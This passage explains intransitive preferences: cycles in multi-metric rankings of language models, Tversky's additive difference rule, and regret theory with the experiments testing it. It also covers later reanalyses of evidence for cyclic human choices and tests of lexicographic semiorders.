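The figure of 51 subjects measures how widespread cycles are, not how frequent. In each subject, groups of three models drawn from 22 can be combined with 20 sets of three metrics in 30,800 ways, and a subject was counted if even one of these combinations produced a cycle. In a separate analysis, Gordienko and colleagues chose 83 sets of models and tested them with many sets of metrics, breaking ties by a fixed rule instead of using a tolerance. Majority rule gave a transitive result in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

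Much of that agreement came from metrics that measured nearly the same thing. Majority rule never cycled with three versions of accuracy, but the transitive share fell to 80.84% with one version of accuracy plus time and length, or a similar mix. A judge is therefore more likely to meet a cycle when its criteria conflict, and adding a near-duplicate of an existing criterion may hide the conflict without resolving it. A judge can sometimes still choose a best model when there is a cycle. When the metrics were accuracy, time and length, one model beat all the others in 84% of cases, including some where the remaining models formed a cycle.

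Averaging each model's ranks across metrics avoids cycles but breaks Arrow's third condition. The researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject this way, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one such addition reversed the order of two of the original models. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

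### Adding up differences

Majority rule discards the size of every difference. A more general rule keeps it. In Tversky's additive difference rule, u₁(x₁) is the subjective value of option x on the first criterion, u₂(x₂) its value on the second, and so on. The judge prefers x to y if and only if

φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] > 0.

Each φ is a difference function, which converts a difference on one criterion into a contribution to the total. It must be continuous and increasing, and φ(−d) must equal −φ(d), so that an advantage for x counts as much as the same disadvantage for y.

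If every φ depends only on the sign of the difference, giving +1, 0 or −1, the result is majority rule. Strictly, this is a limiting case, because such a function jumps at zero and is flat elsewhere. The lexicographic semiorder is another limiting case, in which each φ is zero up to the threshold, then jumps high enough to outweigh all later criteria. Regret theory has a similar form, with possible states of the world in place of criteria, and Guo notes that majority rule is the version that uses only the signs of the differences.

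Tversky argued that comparing differences is often easier than scoring each option. Two candidates' intelligence scores are in the same units, whereas giving one candidate an overall score means combining intelligence with emotional stability. Comparing by criterion also makes it obvious when one option is better in every respect, and lets a chooser cancel differences that roughly balance. A house buyer might decide that one house's better style offsets the other's better location, and then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth its extra price.

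He also expected the presentation to matter. If political candidates appear separately and each covers all the issues, voters are more likely to form an overall score for each one. If a debate takes the issues one at a time, voters are more likely to add up differences. Pointwise scoring resembles the separate appearances. Pairwise judging allows a judge model to add up differences, as voters do in the debate, but doesn't force it to.

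### When the rule is transitive

Adding up differences is harmless if each φ is linear, meaning that it multiplies the difference by a fixed positive weight. The judge can then collect all the terms for x on one side and all those for y on the other, which gives each option a fixed score. Tversky proved how far the rule can depart from this without cycling:

- **One criterion:** preferences are always transitive.
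- **Two criteria:** they are transitive if and only if the two difference functions are the same apart from a change of units, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t.
- **Three or more criteria:** they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear.

The condition for two criteria permits curved functions because the curvature doesn't affect which option the judge prefers. Let x differ from y by d₁ on the first criterion and d₂ on the second. The judge prefers x if φ₂(td₁) + φ₂(d₂) > 0, or equivalently φ₂(td₁) > φ₂(−d₂). Since φ₂ is increasing, this means td₁ + d₂ > 0, so the judge is in effect comparing weighted sums.

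With a third criterion, the curves no longer cancel. Options may differ on only two criteria, so the condition for two must hold for every pair of them, and a suitable choice of units makes all the functions the same φ. Now take three options:

1. B is better than A by a on the first criterion and worse by a on the third. The contributions cancel, so the judge is indifferent.
2. C is better than B by b on the second criterion and worse by b on the third. The judge is again indifferent.
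3. Transitivity requires indifference between A and C. But C is better than A by a on the first criterion and b on the second, and worse by a + b on the third.

So φ(a) + φ(b) must equal φ(a + b) for all such differences, which means that two separate advantages must count exactly as much as one disadvantage of their combined size. The only continuous, increasing functions with this property are linear.

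Q leads P by 1 on two criteria and trails by 2 on the third, so Q is preferred to P if 2φ(1) is larger than φ(2), and P is preferred to Q if it is smaller. The same comparison decides the other two pairs. If φ takes the square root of a difference, the two small leads add up to 2 and the large one counts for about 1.41, which gives the same cycle as majority rule. If φ squares the difference, the small leads still add up to 2 but the large one counts for 4, and the cycle reverses. If φ is linear, the leads cancel and all three pairs tie.

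The theorem guarantees an intransitivity somewhere among the options the criteria could describe, but not in every set a judge sees. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the functions relating differences to their perceived size are typically non-linear, which would make the potential for cycles common. This does not establish how often judges face options that produce a cycle. In a 2018 review of the research, Guo found no experiment that had tested the general additive difference rule, as opposed to special cases such as regret theory.

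Tversky also derived a prediction about choice rates. It assumes that the probability of choosing x over y rises with the total of the contributions and is one half when the total is zero. With three or more criteria, weak stochastic transitivity can then hold across all options only if every φ is linear, in which case strong stochastic transitivity also holds. A judge that satisfied the weak condition everywhere but clearly failed the strong one could not be following this rule.

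### Weighing every criterion and still cycling

X, Y and Z show the problem with only two criteria. Their scores for correctness and clarity are (8, 5), (7, 7) and (6, 9). Suppose a judge squares each difference in correctness, keeping its sign, because it considers large errors disproportionately serious. It multiplies each difference in clarity by 0.75 and adds the two results:

| Comparison | Correctness | Clarity | Total | Verdict |
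|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y against X | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Y |
| Z against Y | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Z |
| Z against X | −4 | +3 | −1 | X |

The judge prefers Z to Y, Y to X, and X to Z. It uses all the scores in every comparison, and a large enough advantage on either criterion could outweigh the other. Doubling the gap between two answers doubles the contribution from clarity but quadruples the one from correctness. Clarity therefore decides the comparisons between neighbours, Z over Y and Y over X, while the gap between X and Z is large enough for correctness to decide in favour of X.

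The cycle appears for any clarity weight between 0.5 and 1. The ranking is X, Y, Z below that range and Z, Y, X above it. Squaring the clarity differences too would remove the cycle, since the two functions would then have the same shape. Leaving the correctness differences unsquared would also remove it, since the rule would then be a weighted sum.

The lexicographic semiorder that put correctness first produced the same cycle, so the cycle's direction doesn't show whether a judge ignores small differences in correctness or gives them less than proportional weight. Lowering X's clarity from 5 to 3 would distinguish these possibilities. A judge following the semiorder would still choose X over Z, because the correctness gap of 2 is enough to decide the comparison before clarity is considered. Under the additive rule, Z's clarity advantage would contribute 4.5 against 4 for X's correctness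 advantage, and the judge would switch to Z.

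## Regret theory and its experiments

Regret theory is a form of the additive difference rule in which the possible outcomes of a bet take the place of criteria. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed it in 1982, and David Bell proposed it independently the same year. They assumed that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they turned down, and anticipate this comparison when choosing. Guo gives the example of someone who gets wet in the rain and regrets going out without an umbrella.

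### Comparing bets state by state

A state of the world is one way the uncertainty can turn out, such as rain or no rain. Each option gives a known result in each state. Let x₁ be what option x gives in the first state, p₁ the probability of that state, and u the utility of a result. The chooser prefers x to y if and only if

p₁Q[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + … + pₙQ[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)] > 0.

Q is a difference function like those in Tversky's rule. It is the satisfaction of having x and missing y, minus the satisfaction of having y and missing x, so swapping the options only reverses its sign. If Q is linear, the rule is the same as expected utility theory. Regret theory instead assumes that doubling a difference more than doubles the size of Q.

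In 1987 Loomes and Sugden replaced Q[u(x) − u(y)] with a more general function, Ψ(x, y). As Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, set it out, this function has three properties:

- **Skew-symmetry:** Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x).
- **Increasingness:** Ψ(x, y) rises as the sum of money x rises.
- **Regret aversion:** if x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

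The third property means that one large regret outweighs two smaller ones that together span the same difference in outcomes. If the inequality were an equality, the theory would reduce to expected utility.

Regret theory was meant to explain choices such as those in the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a bet with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory, because removing an 89% chance of $1 million from each side of the first pair gives the second. They are consistent with regret theory if a separate draw settles each bet. Someone who chooses the 11% chance of $1 million then has an 8.9% chance of getting nothing when the other bet pays $5 million, which is the outcome that causes the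 most regret. Someone who takes the certain $1 million in the first pair never faces that regret.

In regret theory, the states of the world act as criteria and their probabilities as weights, and the same function Q applies to every state. By Tversky's theorem, preferences therefore cannot cycle when there are two equally likely states, but they can when there are three or more, unless Q is linear.

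### What the direction of a cycle reveals

The options P, Q and R from the discussion of majority rule become bets if we treat their three criteria as equally likely states and their scores as prizes. (The bet Q is unrelated to the function Q.) As before, squaring the differences reverses the majority-rule cycle if utility equals the size of the prize. The chooser prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, because one lead of 2 outweighs two deficits of 1. Yet each bet gives a one-third chance each of 1, 2 and 3, and the bets differ only in how their prizes line up across the states. Any theory in which a bet's value depends only on its chances of each prize must therefore rank all three equally.

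Loomes and colleagues proved that regret theory allows only one direction for bets arranged in this way. Call the bets A, B and C, and let their prizes rank A, B, C in the first state, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If someone preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three totals would all be positive, and so would their sum.
2. In the first state, the sum contains Ψ(a, b) + Ψ(b, c) − Ψ(a, c), where a, b and c are the three prizes in descending order.
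3. Regret aversion makes this negative. The other two states contribute negative amounts for the same reason.
4. The sum is therefore negative, which rules out the cycle. The opposite cycle needs a negative sum, so it remains possible.

If the states are equally likely, majority rule gives the cycle that regret theory excludes. The direction of cycles can therefore distinguish between explanations that the number of cycles cannot. Among P, Q and R, a cycle in the regret direction suggests that large differences count for more than in proportion to their size, while a cycle in the opposite direction suggests that they count for less. But direction does not identify a single rule, because a judge that ignores differences of 1 or less among these options cycles in the same direction as a judge that squares the differences.

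### Whether a regretful cycle can be rational

Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that someone who feels regret is not irrational to take it into account consistently. Ending up with A after rejecting B can feel different from ending up with A after rejecting C, and transitivity does not allow for that difference. In 1987 they answered the money pump argument in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, which extended the theory to choices among more than two options. The paper showed that a chooser who follows the theory does not go round in circles or trade their way into bankruptcy, even if their pairwise preferences cycle.

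One reply is that a person who prefers P to Q should pay a little to swap Q for P, although the swap does not improve their chance of any prize. A defender can say that the payment protects them from a large regret. But if regret is part of what the person gets, then "P after rejecting Q" and "P after rejecting R" are different outcomes, and the three preferences no longer form a cycle. The defence then makes the choices reasonable by removing the violation of transitivity. This may be a fair description of the person, but it gives no reason to accept cycles from a chooser who feels nothing about the rejected option.

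### Cycles in choices between bets

The 1991 experiment grew out of a puzzle called preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a long shot at a larger one, but put a higher price on the long shot. Regret theory can explain this as a cycle of preferences. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to a guaranteed sum, and the guaranteed sum to the safer bet. They will choose the safer bet, but price it below that sum and the long shot above it.

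Three other papers had argued that the procedures for eliciting prices and paying participants could produce reversals in people with transitive preferences. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked only for choices between pairs of bets. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, later reused one of their triples, with a draw from 100 numbered tickets to decide the prize:

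| Bet | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $3 | $10 |
| B | $1 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| C | $5 | $5 | $5 |

With squared differences, regret theory favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. Majority rule gives the reverse cycle, because A does better than B on 70 tickets, B better than C on 70, and C better than A on 60. In the 1991 experiment, this triple produced the most cycles, 28%. In another triple, 46 of 200 participants gave the cycle that regret theory predicts and none gave the opposite cycle.

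### Event-splitting

The way the 1991 experiment displayed the bets could also explain its results. When neighbouring columns held the same prizes for both bets, the display merged them. B's $7.50 therefore appeared in two columns beside A but in only one beside C. People tend to give a prize more weight when a display splits its probability into two parts, an effect called event-splitting. This would make B look better beside A than beside C, and so encourage people to choose B over A and C over B. A person could make both choices by valuing each displayed bet separately, without considering regret.

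Birnbaum and Schmidt showed that a transitive model with parameters from earlier data reproduces the whole cycle. The model values B at 5.33 in split form, so B beats A, which is worth 4.33 when split. Merging lowers B to 3.79, so it loses to C, which is worth 5.00. Merging A's two $3 columns raises A to 5.01. A then beats C by only 0.01, so the model explains this third choice much less convincingly than the first two.

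Starmer and Sugden tested in 1998 whether event-splitting caused the cycles. One of their triples was a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. With the original display, 12.2% of participants gave the predicted cycle and 2.2% the opposite one. In a second group, whose displays split each prize the same way in every choice, the figures were similar, at 11.1% and 3.3%. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting was not the cause. Cycles were rarer with a display that merged the columns for each bet separately, perhaps because it made state-by-state comparison harder.

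Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, questioned the comparison between groups. The choice between the £18 and £8 bets looked identical in the first two displays, yet the second group picked the £8 bet significantly less often. The groups may have differed in their taste for risk, which could have hidden an effect of splitting. Humphrey therefore gave every version to the same 80 people, using three sets of prizes and three displays for each set. In each of the nine triples, between 7.5% and 17.5% of people gave the predicted cycle and no more than 2.5% gave the opposite one. The totals were 90 predicted cycles and 7 opposite ones.

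The imbalance was statistically significant in eight of the nine triples, including most of those that controlled for event-splitting. Event-splitting significantly affected choices in only one of the three sets of prizes. It may therefore have added to some of the cycles, but it cannot account for all of them. Raising the expected value of the bets by 75% did not eliminate the cycles either.

### Errors that favour one direction

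Birnbaum and Schmidt raised a more damaging objection. They argued that one direction of cycle can be more common than the other even if nobody has cyclic preferences. Guessing favours neither direction, but occasional errors by people who have a ranking can favour one. Suppose a cautious person ranks C first, B second and A last. A single error, choosing A over C, makes this person's choices form the regret cycle, whereas the opposite cycle takes two errors. In Humphrey's data, this cautious ranking was the most common pattern, or tied for most common, in all nine triples.

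In a single round of choices, 46 of 200 participants showed the predicted cycle, but this does not establish that any of them truly had cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt could fit the data perfectly by assuming that 23% of people truly had the cycle and that errors were equally likely on every choice. They could fit the data equally well by assuming that everyone was transitive, with error rates of 1%, 9% and 31% on the three choices. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to measure the error rates by asking the same question twice.

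They did this with 314 students in California, who faced the triple in the table above in two rounds. All bets used the same three columns, which also removed event-splitting. In each round, 7% or 8% of the students gave the regret cycle, but only 0.6% gave it both times. That is about the share expected if cycling in one round made a student no more likely to cycle in the other, since 8% of 7% is 0.6%. Only four students gave the majority-rule cycle both times.

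A second study, with 103 students in Germany, is slightly more favorable to regret theory. In each round 6% gave the predicted cycle, and 3% gave it in both rounds, well above the 0.4% expected from the same calculation. On a triple from the 1998 experiment, 2% gave the cycle in both rounds. These repeat rates represent only two or three people, so they could reflect a small minority with stable cycles but can't establish its size.

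Guo rejects the evidence on both sides. A large imbalance in direction can occur even when the predicted cycle is extremely rare, so it is weak evidence of how many people follow regret theory. Guo also objects to Birnbaum and Schmidt's error model because its results can depend on which answers the researcher groups as one round. This objection does not affect the 0.6% figure. A student who repeated the cycle gave the predicted answer to all six questions, so the count is the same however the answers are divided into two rounds.

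### Bets built for each person

A failure to find cycles might only mean that the bets were unsuitable. Whether regret theory predicts a cycle depends on a person's utility and Q, and a single set of bets may suit very few people. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, therefore measured both for each of 54 students in Rotterdam and built the bets from the results:

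1. **Equal steps in utility.** The starting amount was €20. The researchers looked for an amount x₁ such that a one-third chance of x₁, with €11 otherwise, was as good as a one-third chance of €20, with €16 otherwise. The step from €20 to x₁ then just made up for getting €11 instead of €16. Repeating the procedure from x₁ gave x₂, and so on to x₅. The average amounts were €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40.
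2. **The shape of Q.** Next they found how large a difference had to be to count three times as much as one step. With a linear Q, the answer would be three steps, from €20 to about €61. On average, a rise to €42.70 was enough, which is less than two steps. Large differences thus appeared to count disproportionately, as regret theory assumes.
3. **The test.** Finally, each student chose between bets made from their own amounts. In one triple, with three equally likely states, the bets were (x₄, x₄, x₂), (x₂, x₅, x₃) and (x₃, x₃, x₄).

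The differences among these three bets, measured in steps, are the same as those among P, Q and R. A student whose function Q gives extra weight to large differences should therefore prefer the first bet to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers excluded four students who seemed confused, and 35 of the remaining 50 had a function of this kind.

Only 6% of the students gave that cycle, and 4% gave its reverse. Over all 14 triples, cycles in the predicted direction averaged 4% and cycles in the opposite direction 6.4%, so even the imbalance found in earlier experiments was absent. Noise is unlikely to explain why cycles were so rare, because when Baillon and colleagues simulated students who followed regret theory but made errors, about half of the responses to a triple were cycles in the more realistic versions. They also tested a later model by Loomes,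 in which the larger of two advantages gets disproportionate attention. Students with a higher value of that model's key parameter cycled more often, but the parameter did not help to predict individual choices.

Prospect theory predicted the choices better, and it is transitive. The weight it gives each prize depends on how the prize ranks within its own bet, not on the bet the person rejects. The answers in the second step, which seemed to reveal regret, also fit prospect theory, because overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones produces the same pattern. The second step therefore could not distinguish the two theories, but the third step could, and regret theory did worse in it.

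Among students whose Q was clearly curved or whose parameter in Loomes's model was clearly high, cycles still tended to run in the direction predicted by the shape of Q, but none of these students cycled on more than three of the 14 triples. Guo considers the study untrustworthy because it counted patterns and relied on Birnbaum and Schmidt's error model. The objection to counting patterns has some force, because the study had too few repetitions to test each student separately and pooled the students for one of its main tests. The objection to the error model is overstated, since Baillon and colleagues used it only to check their results.

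The evidence that people feel regret is stronger than the evidence that regret makes their preferences cycle. Guo cites psychological and physiological evidence that people feel worse when they learn that a rejected option would have done better. The imbalance in direction also appeared in several experiments that controlled for event-splitting. But when researchers repeated the choices or tailored the bets to each person, they found few people with stable regret cycles.

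### From states to criteria

When a judge compares two answers, criteria again take the place of states, and the mathematics is the same. Cycles can arise in more ways with criteria than with equally likely states, because a judge may apply functions of different shapes to differences in correctness and clarity. With states, the same Q applies throughout because every outcome is money. When the functions differ in shape, two criteria are enough for a cycle, as the example with squared correctness showed.

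The psychology of regret does not apply to a judge model comparing answers. Only one state of the world occurs, so a bettor experiences a single difference between the two bets, which may be the painful one. By contrast, an answer's correctness and clarity reach the reader together, and a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other. Nothing more is revealed after the verdict, so the judge has no future disappointment to avoid. The argument that cycles caused by regret are rational therefore does not justify a judge model's cycles. A judge that considers serious errors disproportionately bad can give seriously wrong answers much lower correctness scores. This does not risk a cycle, because the scoring of each answer becomes nonlinear but the comparison of score differences stays linear.

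Event-splitting may also have a counterpart in judge models. Suppose a judge model lists its own criteria for each comparison, scores both answers on each criterion and adds up the scores. For the earlier answers X, Y and Z, a judge that lists correctness and clarity prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because each step gains two points on clarity and loses one on correctness. If the judge then compares X with Z and replaces correctness with accuracy, completeness and reasoning, X may lead by two points on each. X's combined lead of six points exceeds Z's four-point lead on clarity, so the judge prefers X to Z. Its preferences form a cycle even though it added up scores in every comparison.

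## How strong the evidence for cycles in human choice is

Tversky's experiment with five gambles is still the best-known evidence that people's preferences can cycle. Critics have argued that his participants may not have had circular preferences, and that people do not choose between gambles by a lexicographic semiorder. The second criticism has turned out to be stronger than the first.

### How Tversky's result came into doubt

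In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's test of weak stochastic transitivity used the wrong formula to judge whether violations could be due to chance. When a participant's choice rates break an inequality, the closest rates that satisfy it lie on the boundary of what the inequality allows, where the usual formula does not hold. With the right formula, only one of the violations was significant.

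Few researchers noticed the correction to Tversky's paper. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of the paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. They counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice models. The correction also did not end the argument. Iverson later joined a Bayesian reanalysis that favoured Tversky's conclusion over the alternatives it considered.

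Those alternatives did not include a mixture of orderings. As the professor's meeting places show, someone who has a ranking on every occasion can still violate weak stochastic transitivity if the ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed more than 20 studies of people and animals besides Tversky's, and this is their main objection to the literature. They also object to several common shortcuts. Five options allow 20 different three-option cycles, yet some researchers tested for only one. Others ran a separate test on each pair, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Still others pooled the majority choices of many people, which can match a predicted cycle perfectly even if no individual has that cycle.

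Most of the experiments also banned ties, so the tests allowed only strict rankings. Five options have 120 strict rankings, but more than a thousand times as many transitive relations once ties and missing preferences are allowed. The tests therefore check a stricter condition than transitivity. Passing one supports that stricter condition, but failing one is only weak evidence against transitivity.

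### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequalities to 107 datasets pooled across people, including May's and those from several regret experiments. The choice rates violated the inequalities in 12 datasets. The violations were statistically significant in four, and chance alone could produce about five significant violations.

Pooled data are a weak test of whether any individual's preferences cycle. A person who ranks three options agrees with one or two of the three preferences that make up a cycle, while a person with that cycle agrees with all three. If everyone had a ranking, the shares of people agreeing with each preference would therefore add up to at most 2. But if the people with rankings are spread evenly over the six possible orders, they agree with only 1.5 of the preferences on average, so up to a third of the group could share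 the cycle without the total exceeding 2.

The data from individuals are more informative. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but the violation was significant for only one of them, with a p-value of 0.01. The number of broken inequalities is a poor guide to significance. The first participant broke six of the 20 by small amounts and had a p-value of 0.34, while another broke only one and had a p-value of 0.20. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the one significant result could be a false positive, since Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers. That is possible, because if all 18 had transitive preferences, there would be about a one in six chance of at least one result that extreme.

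They then ran their own version with 18 students and no screening. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles:

- **Tversky's gambles**, with the payoffs raised to $22.40–$28.00 to allow for inflation.
- **Gambles with equal expected values** of $8.80, which should make the choices harder.
- **Gambles for gift certificates**, such as about 15 sandwiches or about 40 movie rentals.

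As in Tversky's experiment, discs showed the chances of winning, unrelated gambles separated the repetitions, and each student played one chosen gamble for real.

Only two of the 54 tests found a significant violation, which is no more than chance would produce, and the researchers conclude that there is little evidence of circular preferences. But both violations came from the same student, one with the inflation-adjusted gambles and one with the equal-value gambles, and each had a p-value below 0.01. If the two tests were independent, the chance that any of 18 transitive students would produce both results is less than 1 in 500. This student probably departed from a mixture of strict rankings, though the reason could be that the student was forced to choose between gambles they considered equal.

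Counting cycles would not have identified this student. With the equal-value gambles, 46 of the student's 200 sets of three choices were circular. Another student had 55, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average, but that student's choices were compatible with a mixture of rankings.

The same method found no significant violations among five people in one earlier experiment, but four among 12 gray jays choosing between food options in another.

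### What the mixture test can miss

With three options, a mixture of rankings permits two-thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates, only slightly fewer than the three-quarters that weak stochastic transitivity permits. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already pointed out that many people could violate transitivity systematically without breaking either condition. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half of all occasions, and has the reverse cycle on the other half. Their preferences are never transitive, yet they choose each option in a pair half the time, and a mixture of rankings can produce exactly these rates.

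Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture containing circular preferences might fit the same data. They argue that the transitive mixture should be kept until a better model replaces it, because it is simpler and makes riskier predictions for larger sets of options. To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated 1,000 choosers whose choice rates broke the inequalities for five gambles, and the test rejected the mixture for 76.6% of them. But they drew these choosers evenly from all the combinations of rates that break the inequalities, so the figure does not measure how often the test would reject the mixture for someone who mostly follows a ranking and only sometimes cycles.

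The test also assumes that each choice is an independent draw from the same mixture. Inserting unrelated gambles makes this more plausible, but people may keep one ranking for a long stretch of an experiment and then switch to another. Their 20 answers about a pair then carry less information than 20 independent answers, and the calculated p-values can be wrong. Pooling the answers also hides which choices occurred together, information that would show whether someone had a ranking or a cycle at any given time.

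### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum and Gutierrez analysed whole patterns of answers. Their true-and-error model assumes that each person has one true preference on every pair and sometimes reports it wrongly. A person's true preferences may form a ranking or a cycle. Each pair has its own error rate, which the researchers estimate by asking the same question twice.

Let e be the error rate for a choice between A and B. A person gives different answers in the two rounds only by making exactly one error, so

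share who change their answer = 2e(1 − e).

If 32% of people change their answer, e is 0.2. Now let p be the share who truly prefer A. The people who choose A both times are those who prefer A and make no errors, plus those who prefer B and make two:

share who choose A twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

With an error rate of 0.2, p is one half if 34% choose A twice, and zero if only 4% do.

The same reasoning applies to patterns of answers on three pairs. As in the regret experiments, one error can turn a ranking into a cycle, but repeating the cycle requires making the same error in the second round. If the error rate on that pair is 10%, only about 1% of people will get it wrong both times, so repeated cycles are much stronger evidence than cycles that appear once.

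Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked several hundred people to choose between Tversky's gambles, once with the better option listed first and once with the order reversed. They estimated the share with true cycles from gambles a, c and e, and they also counted how many people met a version of Tversky's screening criterion:

| How people saw the chances of winning | People | Estimated true cycles | Met the screening criterion |
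|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, prizes of $4–$5 | 417 students | 5% | 8% |
| Numbers, prizes of $400–$500 | 327 students | 1% | 9% |
| Discs with numbers | 161 students | 1.8% | 6% |
| Discs with numbers | 139 web volunteers | 1.1% | 19% |
| Discs only | 160 students | 5.8% | 17% |
| Discs only | 201 web volunteers | 5.8% | 27% |

The 5% in the top row includes people with the reverse of Tversky's cycle, and only five of the 417 students gave his predicted cycle in both rounds. When the researchers allowed some students to be more careless than others, the estimate fell to 3%. This adjustment matters because the simpler model did not fit the data from the two numerical versions well.

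Comparing only gambles a, c and e can miss a cycle. Each is two steps from the next, so someone who ignores a one-step difference in probability but notices a two-step difference would rank them e, c, a. Across all five gambles, that person's preferences would still cycle, because they would prefer the higher payoff between neighbours but e to a. Such people were also rare in the full set of answers. In the two numerical versions, five of the 417 students and ten of the 327 consistently preferred the higher payoff in all four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a.

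In both numerical versions, the majority in all ten pairs chose the gamble with the higher probability of winning, which gives the ranking e, d, c, b, a. The priority heuristic correctly predicted only three of the ten majority choices, even though these gambles lie within the range where it is supposed to work.

### Trouble telling the discs apart

The cycles were more common when people saw only discs. The model could fit those answers only if some people truly had circular preferences, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez firmly rejected the hypothesis that nobody did.

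They propose that these people could not see the difference between two similar discs. Someone who sees the same chance of winning in both gambles will choose the larger prize. The difference between a and e is visible, so the same person may prefer the better chance there. The person can cycle even while weighing prizes and probabilities together, because the threshold is a limit on what they can see. Under a lexicographic semiorder, the same cycle arises because the chooser ignores small differences even when they are visible.

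To separate these explanations, the researchers gave the students in the disc experiment two further choices:

- a 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25, or a 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25
- a 95% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25, or a 95% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25

In each choice, both gambles offer the same chance of the larger prize. Someone following a lexicographic semiorder would therefore ignore that chance and give the same answer to both questions. Someone who weighs prizes by their chances would tend to take the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Of the 37 students who met Tversky's screening criterion, 26 answered this way both times. Most of the apparent cyclers were therefore not following a lexicographic semiorder, though some probably met the criterion by chance.

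Perception may also explain part of the gap between these results and older ones. Three earlier replications classified between 33% and 52% of participants as intransitive, but two of them used Tversky's screening criterion, which some people would meet by choosing at random. Tversky presented his gambles on separate cards, whereas Birnbaum and Gutierrez lined up the discs on a screen, which made small differences easier to see. This difference in presentation cannot be the whole explanation, because in one of the older experiments, four of 11 people who read the chances as text on a computer screen also met the criterion.

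### Testing the rule without looking for cycles

Finding few cycles does not refute the lexicographic semiorder, because the rule produces rankings when the threshold is very low or very high. Guo found that lexicographic semiorders and transitive rankings each fitted nearly everyone's majority choices in Tversky's experiment and two later ones. When Guo allowed people to err on no more than 10% of trials, the semiorder fitted about half the participants in the two later experiments and almost none of Tversky's. In the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, the semiorder fitted all 18 students on each of two sets of cash gambles, but it fitted only eight of them when the order of criteria and the thresholds had to be the same for both sets.

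Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, derived three predictions of lexicographic semiorder models that hold for every order of criteria and every set of thresholds. People's choices can violate each prediction without forming a cycle.

**Priority dominance** means that once the most important criterion decides a choice, no change in the other criteria can reverse it. Birnbaum offered 238 students these two choices:

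| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Estimated share preferring the safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 10% chance of $98, otherwise $20 | 93% |
| 99% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 10% chance of $22, otherwise $20 | 10% |

The safer gamble's minimum is $20 higher in both rows. If a student compared the minimums first and that difference settled the choice in the top row, it should settle the other choice too. A student who compared the largest prizes first could switch, so Birnbaum ran similar tests for the largest prize and for its probability. Someone following a lexicographic semiorder can fail some of these tests, but not all three. In each round, half the students gave a pattern of answers that failed all three tests. Of the 119 students who repeated all their answers exactly, 96 gave that pattern, and only 15 gave one that any of 480 versions of the semiorder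 could produce.

**Attribute integration** means that two changes, each too small to reverse a choice, can reverse it together. A lexicographic semiorder rules this out because it never adds up advantages. Birnbaum tested it with 242 students:

| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Chose the safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% |
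| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% |

Most students chose the safer gamble when both the chance of $100 and the minimums were lowered, but not when only one was. This result also counts against the idea that students switch between different lexicographic semiorders from one trial to the next. Under any such rule, someone who takes the safer gamble in the bottom row does so because of either the probability or the minimum, and the same reason would have led them to take it in one of the two rows above. The share choosing it in the bottom row should therefore be at most 55%, the sum of the shares in the other two rows (33% and 22%). It was 79%, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

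**Attribute interaction** means that changing something two options have in common can reverse the choice between them. Birnbaum asked 153 students to choose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20. Both gambles had the same chance of paying the larger prize. When that chance was 1%, 83% of the students chose the safer gamble, but only 17% did when it was 99%. A lexicographic semiorder cannot explain this change, because under that rule a criterion on which two options are equal never affects the choice.

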